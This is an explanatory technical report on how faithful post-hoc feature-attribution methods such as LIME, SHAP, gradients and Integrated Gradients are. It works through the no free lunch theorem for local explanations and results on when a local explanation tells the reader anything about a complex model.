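# How model complexity, data and the choice of method affect the faithfulness of AI explanations

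## What a post-hoc explanation is and what makes it faithful

Many machine-learning models make predictions in ways that nobody can follow by inspecting the model. A deep neural network may combine millions of learned numbers before it labels a scan as showing a tumour, and an ensemble of a thousand decision trees is hardly easier to trace. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a prediction that a separate procedure computes after training, without changing the model. It is usually a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a patient's age) a number for its importance to one prediction. LIME and SHAP are two widely used procedures for producing these numbers. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model does, and many papers call this fidelity.

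Faithfulness seems to depend on much more than the choice of explanation method. In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Velmurugan and colleagues compared LIME with SHAP and found neither clearly superior. They concluded that fidelity is affected by how the model and the explanation method work, and by the complexity of the model and data. They tested only tree-based models, so it remains open how far this conclusion extends and whether one method is better in some settings. Weighing the evidence on whether one method is better requires some knowledge of what each method computes, because the methods do not all compute the same kind of quantity.

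### How the main methods work

In what follows, f is the model, x is the input, and f(x) is a single number such as the probability of one class.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME explains the output of a model f on an input x without access to the model's internals. It first represents x as a row of on/off switches, which might record whether each word is present or whether each patch of an image is visible or greyed out. It then turns off random subsets of the switches, runs the model on each altered input and records the outputs. LIME gives each altered input z a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ is a width that the user sets, so closer variants count for more. Finally, it fits a linear model g to the recorded outputs by minimising the weighted sum of (f(z) −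 g(z))², with a cap on the number of nonzero coefficients. These coefficients are the explanation, and g is a surrogate that imitates f only near x.

Numbers in a table have no natural "off" value, so LIME divides each continuous feature into bins by quantile, as *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes. The same paper notes that similarity between two rows of a table can be defined in many ways. The neighbourhood, meaning the set of altered inputs over which the explanation should predict the model's behaviour, therefore depends partly on the user's choices. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is highly non-linear even close to x, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits its own samples and showing users the result. The on/off switches can also be too crude. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned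 photographs "retro", no selection of image patches will show why.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the d features, and the payoff v(S) of a group of features S is the output to expect from the model when only the values of those features are known. Feature i then receives

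φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over all groups that leave out i. The second bracket is the change in expected output when feature i joins the group. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the features arrive in random order. The SHAP value is therefore the average change that a feature brings, over all orders of arrival, and the values of all features together add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

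Most models cannot run with features missing, so computing v(S) means averaging the model's output over possible values of the missing features. The conditional average uses values that plausibly occur with the known ones, while the interventional average draws values from background data regardless of the known ones. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average, then approximated it by assuming that features are independent, which made the calculation manageable. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) recount the dispute that followed. Janzing and colleagues objected that the conditional average confuses association with causation, and Aas and colleagues objected that the interventional average evaluates the model at combinations of values that never occur. The two averages are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

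Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d groups of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at roughly 20 features, which gives more than a million groups. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys ways to avoid calculating every group, some suited to any model and some to a single type. Kernel SHAP works on any model. It samples groups of features and fits a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derived its weights so that the regression returns the exact Shapley values when it covers every group. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly. For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient.

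Lundberg and Lee also proved that, among attributions that add up feature by feature, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: they sum to the prediction, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same. This uniqueness theorem does not settle which method is best. It assumes a fixed v(S), so it does not determine which average to use for the missing features, and it does not apply to methods that measure something other than a share of the output.

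The gradient is one such method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) proposed explaining an image classifier by the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network. The derivative is the rate at which the score changes when one pixel changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient maps of images tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) traced this to derivatives that change sharply between images a person could not tell apart. Its remedy is to average the gradients from n copies of the input, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 samples changed little, but they judged this by eye because they had no correct answer to compare against. A cleaner map is not necessarily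 more faithful, and they allowed that the speckle might be a true description of the network.

The gradient has another weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a function of one variable. Let f rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stay flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only thing that could have brought the output up to 1. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to x, adding up gradients on the way:

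IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), so in the flat example x has an attribution of 1. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both work as designed. Sundararajan and colleagues took the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value along the entire path. The Shapley rule gives each variable half the credit, since neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They also used a list of axioms to argue for Integrated Gradients, their own method, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later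 work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper's four replacement theorems each single out Integrated Gradients within a specified class of methods and under a specified set of axioms, so a reader can still prefer other axioms.

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) slid a grey square across an image and recorded how the classifier's output changed at each position. For a single feature i, the attribution is the model's output f(x) minus its output when i is set to a reference value, often zero. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that the size of the square changes the result considerably. In their example, only the larger squares produced a map centred on the main subject of the picture.

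### One model, two correct rankings

A simple linear model shows how much these quantities can differ. Suppose f = 2·x₁ + x₂ and both features average 0 in the data. For the input (0.5, 4), the prediction is 5.

The gradient is (2, 1). To compute the SHAP values, we need the expected output for each group of known features, which is 0 with neither known, 1 with only x₁ known, 4 with only x₂ known, and 5 with both known. Learning x₁ adds 1 whether or not x₂ is already known, and learning x₂ adds 4 whether or not x₁ is, so the SHAP values are (1, 4). The gradient ranks x₁ higher and SHAP ranks x₂ higher, and both are correct. The gradient shows which feature would move the output more if both rose by the same small amount, since an extra 0.1 on x₁ adds 0.2, against 0.1 for x₂. The SHAP values explain why this prediction is 5 rather than the average of 0, with x₂ accounting for four of the five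 units.

The other methods fall on one side or the other, and LIME can fall on both. The table shows each method's result for this model and input, with no limit on the number of LIME coefficients.

| Method and setting | x₁ | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | x₁ |
| SmoothGrad, any noise level | 2 | 1 | x₁ |
| LIME, linear fit to the raw values | 2 | 1 | x₁ |
| LIME, on/off switches with "off" meaning 0 | 1 | 4 | x₂ |
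| Occlusion, replacing a feature with 0 | 1 | 4 | x₂ |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 4 | x₂ |
| SHAP, both averages 0, independent features | 1 | 4 | x₂ |
| SHAP, average of x₂ equal to 4 | 1 | 0 | x₁ |
| SHAP, conditional version, correlation 0.5 | −0.875 | 5.875 | x₂ |

The last two rows keep the model and the input and change only the data. If x₂ averages 4 instead of 0, an input with x₂ = 4 is average for that feature, and SHAP gives it a score of zero. In the final row, the features are jointly normal with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, so when x₂ is 4, the expected value of x₁ is about 2. The actual value of 0.5 is lower, so x₁ gets a negative score even though its coefficient is positive and its value is above average.

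Ancona and colleagues drew the same distinction using a linear model of two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, whose gradient is (1.05, 10). They called sensitivities such as these "local" attributions and contributions relative to a baseline "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) reverses the labels, calling the coefficient wⱼ the global attribution, since it is the same at every input, and wⱼxⱼ the local one. The terms "sensitivity" and "contribution" avoid this confusion. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) argues that the two capture subtly different aspects of a model and that researchers should compare them separately. The distinction also matters in tests that use transparent models, where anyone can see how the model uses its features. Even for a linear regression, a researcher must decide whether the correct answer is the coefficient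 or the contribution before scoring any method against it.

### What faithfulness means

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge reads one alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

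Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not measure faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output. Scoring explanations against human-provided labels fails for a similar reason, because those labels record how a person would have done the task.

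They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or within a given region of the inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it departs from the model, and if such counterexamples were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. This view fits the 2021 finding well, because if faithfulness varies with the setting, there may be a most faithful method for one model on one dataset but none in general.

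Following earlier work by Messalas and colleagues, Velmurugan and colleagues divide faithfulness into external and internal fidelity. External fidelity is agreement with the model's output, and internal fidelity is agreement with the way the model reaches that output. DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, argues for checking them separately in its guide to evaluating explanations, because a surrogate can match a model's predictions without relying on the same reasoning. For example, suppose that x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data for the two-feature model 2·x₁ + x₂. The surrogate 3·x₁ then reproduces every output, so it has perfect external fidelity, but it wrongly implies that the model ignores x₂.

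It is less clear how far into the model "internal" fidelity should reach. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks that give the same output for every possible input also receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. A method that follows this rule can describe how the output depends on the features but not the steps inside the network. For feature attributions, internal fidelity therefore usually means correctly describing how the model uses its inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests rely on a related assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike. They did not endorse this assumption, and it is easy to doubt when features are correlated. On the data above, 3·x₁ and 2·x₁ + x₂ always give the same predictions but use the features differently.

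### Faithful to the model, which may be wrong

A faithful explanation reflects how the model works, whether or not the model predicts well. Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. If LIME was right about the model, the explanation was faithful and the model was bad despite its high accuracy. An unfaithful explanation that highlighted theological words would have looked much better.

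An explanation can be faithful to a model without being true of the phenomenon the model predicts. Oh and Jin, in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), consider scientists who train an accurate model of a phenomenon, explain the model, and treat the explanation as a finding about the phenomenon. They argue that this inference fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Reliability is how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model. Neither requires the model to use the mechanism that produces the outcomes, so a model that predicts them in a different way could still be reliable and have a faithful explanation. On their account, a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which then needs support from theory or from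 experiments on the phenomenon itself.

Evaluations in medicine can easily confuse faithfulness with plausibility, because it is tempting to judge an explanation by whether it marks the tumour. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, separates fidelity from plausibility, consistency and usefulness. In a case study, the researchers ran a lesion detector on synthetic mammograms and compared heatmaps from two methods with the known position of the lesion. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network to see what they contribute, matched the position better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's internal activity. The researchers count this match as plausibility. It does not establish fidelity, because a faithful heatmap would miss the lesion if the detector relied on something else in the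 image.

### What can differ between two studies

Two studies of the same explanation method can reach different conclusions about its faithfulness because they use different models. The type of model matters, whatever its complexity. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient methods can't show which features matter. Researchers measure complexity by tree depth, number of nodes, number of parameters or curvature, and these measures can conflict. For example, a network with millions of parameters may compute a function that is nearly linear around most inputs.

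The data also matter. Extra features multiply the groups that SHAP must average over and spread LIME's samples more thinly. Continuous columns have to be split into bins, text into words that can be deleted, and images into patches. When features are correlated, the two versions of SHAP give different results, and altered inputs may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

Methods also differ in their settings, which include the kernel width, sample count and coefficient limit in LIME, the background data in SHAP, the baseline in Integrated Gradients, the noise level in SmoothGrad and the patch size in occlusion. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share such choices. Their argument is persuasive for exact calculations like those in the table, but it leaves out error. LIME and Kernel SHAP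 both rely on random samples, so two runs with identical settings can differ, and a linear surrogate can fit a curved function badly. In those cases an attribution misses the quantity it was meant to estimate, and one method can be more accurate than another.

Measures of faithfulness also vary. A common test alters the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. In the two-feature model, resetting x₂ to its average of 0 changes the output by 4, while resetting x₁ to 0 changes it by only 1, so SHAP's ranking, which puts x₂ first, scores higher. If the test instead adds 0.1 to the top feature, the output changes by 0.2 for x₁ and by 0.1 for x₂, so the gradient's ranking, which puts x₁ first, scores higher.

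## A proof that no explanation method is best in every neighbourhood

In the two-feature model, changing the test changed which method scored higher. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved a theorem about such reversals. They wanted to explain why methods disagree about the same prediction, and to give practitioners a better way to choose between them than personal preference. They first showed that eight popular methods, despite their different origins, all fit a simple model to the black box around the input. The methods differ only in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the misfit.

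### Eight methods as one procedure

Han and colleagues call the shared procedure local function approximation. Its ingredients are the black-box model f, the input x₀, a class G of simple models, a distribution Z of random alterations ξ, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a simple model g is from f at an altered input. The explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimises E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z.

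g* is the simple model with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood. The average loss must be zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input. For all eight methods, G is the class of linear models, and the coefficients of g* are the attributions.

Two of the eight methods have not yet appeared in this report. C-LIME is a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to continuous features instead of switching them off. Gradient × Input multiplies the derivative for each feature by that feature's value.

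| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x₀ plus Gaussian noise of width σ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x₀ plus Gaussian noise of width σ | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x₀ plus Gaussian noise, as σ shrinks to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x₀ times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | x₀ times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
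| LIME | Random features set to 0, weighted by closeness to x₀ | Squared error |
| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to 0, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to 0 | Squared error |

Squared error compares the outputs of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the best match is the average slope of f over the neighbourhood. With Gaussian noise, that average is SmoothGrad. As the noise approaches zero, the average becomes the gradient at x₀. If the alteration scales the whole input by a number between 0 and 1, the average is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. The choice of loss sometimes makes no difference. C-LIME and SmoothGrad use the same noise but different losses, and with enough samples they converge to the same explanation.

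LIME and Kernel SHAP differ only in how they weight the altered inputs. With M features, Kernel SHAP gives a group of k present features a weight proportional to (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where C(M, k) is the number of groups of size k. For four features, this is 0.25 for a group of one or three and 0.125 for a group of two. Kernel SHAP therefore gives the most weight to inputs that keep almost all or almost none of the features, while LIME gives the most to those that keep almost all.

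The framework is stricter than LIME in two ways. It requires f and g to take the same kind of input, so by this standard a surrogate that uses on/off switches does not approximate a model of continuous features. It also calls for the usual machine-learning precautions, such as holding back some altered inputs to check the fit. Han and colleagues knew of no LIME implementation that did this, and without such a check a surrogate can overfit a small sample.

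Some well-known methods fall outside the framework. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass scores backwards through a network by their own rules, so they can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. An approximation of that function would be the same for both networks. Han and colleagues also exclude guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, which produce heatmaps for images, because they regard the output of these methods as partly or wholly independent of the model.

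### Two slopes for one curve

The function f(x) = x² shows why the neighbourhood matters. Suppose we explain its prediction at x = 1, where the output is 1 and the gradient is 2. Removing the feature by setting it to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the slope between those two points is 1. SmoothGrad and C-LIME also give 2, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give 1 when zero is used as the baseline and as the value of a removed feature.

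Each slope predicts how the output will change when x changes:

| Change in x | True change in output | Predicted with slope 2 | Predicted with slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| −1 (removal) | −1 | −2 | −1 |

For the small step, the gradient is off by 0.01 and the removal slope by 0.11. For removal, the gradient is off by 1 and the removal slope is exact. The two are equally wrong when x falls by half. The removal slope is closer for any larger decrease, and the gradient is closer for any smaller decrease or any increase. Neither method is wrong, since each fits a line to the part of the curve it samples.

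### The no free lunch theorem

The theorem generalises this example to any model that the simple class cannot reproduce. It uses a distance between the model and the class,

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs x of the loss between f and g at x ].

Each simple model has a worst-case loss, which is its loss at the input where it is furthest from f. The distance is the smallest of these worst-case losses, and it is zero if f is itself in G.

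Suppose an explanation g* has a loss of at most ε everywhere in its own neighbourhood Z₁. The theorem guarantees another neighbourhood Z₂ of x₀ in which the largest loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

Let x_adv be the input where g* does worst. The loss there is at least d(f, G), because no member of the class has a smaller worst-case loss. Let Z₂ consist of points drawn uniformly from the line segment between x₀ and x_adv. This neighbourhood contains x_adv, so the largest loss in it is at least d(f, G). The argument makes no assumption about the type of model, the loss or the first neighbourhood, and it does not use ε. The theorem is therefore informative only when ε is smaller than d(f, G), meaning that the explanation was good where it was fitted.

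For x² with inputs between 0 and 2 and absolute error as the loss, the best line is 2x − 0.5. It misses the curve by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle, so d(f, G) = 0.5. The gradient's line, the tangent at 1, misses by 1 at each end. The removal line, which passes through the points at 0 and 1, misses by 2 at x = 2. Both errors exceed 0.5, consistent with the theorem. If x could be any real number, the distance would be infinite, because the gap between the curve and any line grows without limit. The size of the guaranteed failure therefore depends on which inputs count as possible.

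Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. Given a neighbourhood, a loss and a class of simple models, the best explanation is by definition the model g* in that class that minimises the average loss over the neighbourhood.

### Model recovery and the choice of method

The theorem alone does not help anyone choose a method, so Han and colleagues added a guiding principle for the case where the theorem does not apply. If f is a member of G, a good method should return f for at least one setting of its noise. They call this principle model recovery and treat it as a sanity check.

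For linear models of continuous features, the methods that add noise to the input (the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME) return the coefficients and pass. The other five return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value and fail. For the two-feature model at (0.5, 4), the first group returns (2, 1) and the second returns (1, 4). Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which evaluates f at the altered input but g at the alteration ξ. Evaluating both at the altered input would fix this. Integrated Gradients would then no longer multiply by the input as its final step, and Gradient × Input would become the plain gradient.

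This failure is weak evidence against the five methods. Only the coefficient satisfies the principle for a linear model, although the contribution is an equally correct answer. The user also knows the input and can divide each contribution by the feature's value to recover the coefficient, unless that value is zero.

On/off alterations are also unreliable for any continuous model that oscillates between a feature's "on" and "off" values. Suppose f(x) = sin(πx) and the prediction to be explained is at x = 1. The output is 0 both at x = 1 and when the feature is set to zero. A method that can only keep or remove the feature will therefore assign it no effect, although the output rises to 1 at x = 0.5. The functions sin(2πx) and sin(3πx) also give 0 at both settings, so the method cannot distinguish the three functions, however many samples it takes.

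Han and colleagues therefore base their recommendations on the type of input. For continuous features, they recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or the repaired versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For binary features, such as whether a word is present, small continuous changes are meaningless, so they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or occlusion. For discrete features with several values, such as number of children, none of the eight methods is suitable, because none makes general discrete changes and on/off changes can miss what happens in between. Users would have to design a method by specifying the simple class, the neighbourhood, the loss and how the alteration combines with the input. Han and colleagues sketch one such design, a sparse SmoothGrad that adds a penalty for each nonzero coefficient.

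A neighbourhood can pass the recovery check without being sensible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, added Gaussian noise to five numerical columns of Adult, a dataset of US census records. About 73 per cent of the resulting records were physically impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. When a person has no gains and no losses, the noise makes each figure negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four. Noise that preserved the correlations between columns did no better. A method that adds Gaussian noise can therefore recover a linear model perfectly and still, on data like these, describe a non-linear model's behaviour largely on impossible records.

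### Three experiments

Han and colleagues tested the framework on two datasets. One has 2,938 observations of countries from 2000 to 2015, with 20 continuous features used to predict life expectancy. The other has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 continuous features used to predict whether the applicant would fall 90 days behind on payments. For each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks, with three, five and eight hidden layers of eight units. They explained predictions for 100 randomly chosen test points.

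The first experiment compared seven of the methods, as implemented in a standard software library, with versions rebuilt from the framework. Each rebuilt version gave explanations very close to those of the original, which supports the mathematical equivalence. The explanations also formed two clusters, one from SmoothGrad and the gradient, and the other from LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input.

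In the second experiment, the black box was the linear or logistic regression. SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered its weights, and the other five methods recovered the weights multiplied by the input, as the theory predicts.

The third experiment was a perturbation test. For each explanation, the researchers altered the k features with the highest or lowest scores and measured how far the prediction moved. If an explanation is good, altering its top features should move the prediction much more than altering its bottom ones. When the researchers set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. This pattern held for both top and bottom features, across both datasets and all the models.

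This swap is strong evidence that the choice of test can decide which method wins. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the pattern also held for the linear regression, where d(f, G) = 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. As in the two-feature model, each test favours the methods that report the matching quantity, even when no method approximates the model badly.

The neural networks may not have been a demanding test of non-linearity either. On the credit data they reached 75 per cent accuracy, against 74 per cent for logistic regression, and on life expectancy their test error was only about 16 to 17 per cent lower than linear regression's. Gradient × Input also clustered with the removal methods, as it must for a linear function but need not for a curved one. For x² at x = 1, for example, Gradient × Input gives 2, whereas removal gives 1. These results suggest, but do not prove,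 that the networks were close to linear over much of the data.

The dependence on the test extends beyond these experiments. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes every faithfulness metric by a distribution of comparisons, a way of assessing each comparison and a rule for combining the assessments. The distribution is the metric's neighbourhood, so choosing a metric also means choosing the region where an explanation must be accurate.

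### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem guarantees that a bad neighbourhood exists, but that neighbourhood may not matter in practice. The point x_adv may be far from x₀, or it may be an impossible record like those in Burger's samples. The theorem also concerns the largest loss in the new neighbourhood, whereas the methods minimise the average loss. An explanation could fit well along most of the line between x₀ and x_adv and have a large error only near x_adv.

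Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a related result about averages. Suppose a simplified model's average loss is within a small ε₀ of the true model's overall, but at least δ higher within some region A. If a fraction λ of the data comes from A and the rest from the original population, the simplified model's average loss exceeds the true model's by at least λδ − ε₀. With δ = 0.5, ε₀ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.04. Li's loss measures error in predicting real outcomes, but the same algebra works if it measures disagreement with a black box.

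The formula guarantees only a small gap when the shift in the data is small, and in this example a shift of 2 per cent or less does not guarantee any gap. This is weaker than Li's conclusion that a small shift is enough to reveal the faults in any simplifying explanation. Li also recommends combining many explanations instead of relying on one. The result improves on the original theorem in one respect, because region A lies within the population that the explanation was meant to cover.

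The theorem still allows one method to clearly beat another in a fixed neighbourhood. Its name comes from theorems in learning and optimisation, some of which show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, but Han and colleagues do not prove such a result for explanation methods. Burger's work contains an example of one method beating another. He trained a random forest of 100 trees on six columns of the Adult data and explained 250 predictions with two versions of LIME, which shared its fitting procedure. One version used LIME's own random samples, and the other resampled real records close to the input. He compared each surrogate with the forest on the 50 nearest records that neither had used. The mean squared disagreement was 0.0172 with LIME's samples and 0.0064 with real records, and the version using real records had the lower average in all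 ten random splits of the data.

Resampling was better in this test for someone who wants to know how the model treats similar real people. This does not show that resampling is better in general, because Burger scored both versions on nearby real records, which resemble the data the second version was fitted to. The two versions also differed in several other ways, including how widely they sampled.

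One method can even perform best across many models when the type of neighbourhood is fixed. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to produce explanations and compared it with between 8 and 14 existing methods on 12 tasks involving images, text and tables. They ranked the methods on ten faithfulness metrics and averaged the ranks. DeepFaith came first on ten tasks and tied for first on the other two. All ten metrics involve removing or restoring features, so they test variations on a single kind of neighbourhood, and the result is consistent with the no free lunch theorem.

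The size of DeepFaith's lead is less convincing. Its training rewards scores that predict the effect of removing features, and Guo and colleagues used the same ten metrics to select its training examples. They also ran LIME and Kernel SHAP with 10 samples per explanation, whereas Han and colleagues used 1,000, the number at which their explanations had stabilised. Guo and colleagues' proof that one explanation can be optimal on all ten metrics assumes that a single set of scores is best for every collection of removed features, which may not be true when features interact.

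Specifying the type of neighbourhood may not be enough, because its size also matters. Burger trained a small neural network on a two-dimensional problem and fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points on its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 from the explained point. Only 4.3 per cent of the samples fell that close, so the overall score mostly measured the fit further away.

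A surrogate is usually easier to fit in a smaller neighbourhood, if it is also tested there. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), narrowing the neighbourhood made explanations with five coefficients more accurate on three of four benchmarks. The widest neighbourhood weighted all on/off combinations of features equally, and the narrowest changed about one feature in seven. On Adult, the error fell to about a third of its value in the widest neighbourhood. Narrowing did not help on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, perhaps because the model had little local structure to capture.

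Two explanations can be equally accurate in the same neighbourhood and still rank the features differently. In Burger's forest experiment, shuffling every column of the resampled records independently left the disagreement almost unchanged, at 0.0066 against 0.0064, but changed the top-ranked feature in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when a new sample was drawn. Han and colleagues are right that the neighbourhood and the loss determine the best approximation, but several different sets of coefficients may be nearly as good.

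Later authors have mostly built on the framework. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) still group the same eight methods under it, and argue that linear approximation also underlies methods that attribute a model's behaviour to its training data or internal components. Sarpong and Commey list five choices behind an attribution: the distribution of altered inputs, the meaning of a missing feature, the reference input, the path between reference and input, and the rule for passing scores through a network. Their list covers methods such as DeepLIFT that Han and colleagues had to leave out. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, and that researchers should report these choices along with the attribution.

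The theorem guarantees no failure when the model belongs to the simple class, and only a small one when the model is close to it. If a line stays within 0.01 of the model at every possible input, then d(f, G) is at most 0.01, and the guaranteed failure may be too small to matter. The distance grows as the model departs further from linearity. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove separate limits that depend on how complex the model is allowed to be.

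## Proofs that complex models limit what a local explanation can tell

The no free lunch theorem guarantees that a linear explanation of a curved model fails in some neighbourhood, but the explanation may still be accurate in the neighbourhood it was made for. Günther and colleagues ask what a person can learn about a model's other predictions from the explanation of one. They conjectured that if every prediction of a model has a useful local explanation, the model must already be simple. They prove versions of this conjecture for tabular data and four types of explanation: gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals.

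An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above 40,000 and no missed payments". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same label from the model as the original input. A counterfactual is an input that gets a different label, such as the same loan applicant with a higher income.

### What counts as informative

Let F be the class of models that the recipient of the explanation initially considers possible, such as all linear models. The prediction f(x₀) rules out every model in F with a different output at x₀. The explanation then rules out any remaining model that would have a different explanation at x₀. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this second step narrows the predictions that the model could make at other inputs.

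The formal definition uses n other inputs drawn at random from the data. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability over the draw, it excludes some set of outputs on those inputs that the prediction alone allows. Otherwise, it is uninformative.

The model 2·x₁ + x₂ predicts 5 at the input (0.5, 4). If the recipient of an explanation knows only this prediction and that the model is linear, infinitely many combinations of coefficients and intercept are possible. The gradient (2, 1) leaves only one, because it gives the coefficients, and the intercept must then be 5 − 1 − 4 = 0. The gradient is informative because it lets the recipient work out every other prediction.

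A faithful explanation can be uninformative. One that repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but rules out no models. An explanation can also rule out a few models and still be uninformative. The gradient of a decision tree is zero wherever it exists, so learning that it is zero rules out only trees that split exactly at x₀. Shifting such a split slightly gives a tree that the explanation allows and that has the same outputs on the sample. An explanation can also be uninformative because the recipient already knows what it reports. If every model in F has the gradient (1, 1), reporting that gradient adds nothing.

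The table summarises the main results, which assume that the features are continuous and that every region of the input space has nonzero probability.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Linear functions with tiny wiggles; functions with bounded gradients; all polynomials | Linear functions; functions with bounded gradients that change slowly; polynomials of bounded degree and coefficients |
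| SHAP, interventional average | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of bounded depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of bounded depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
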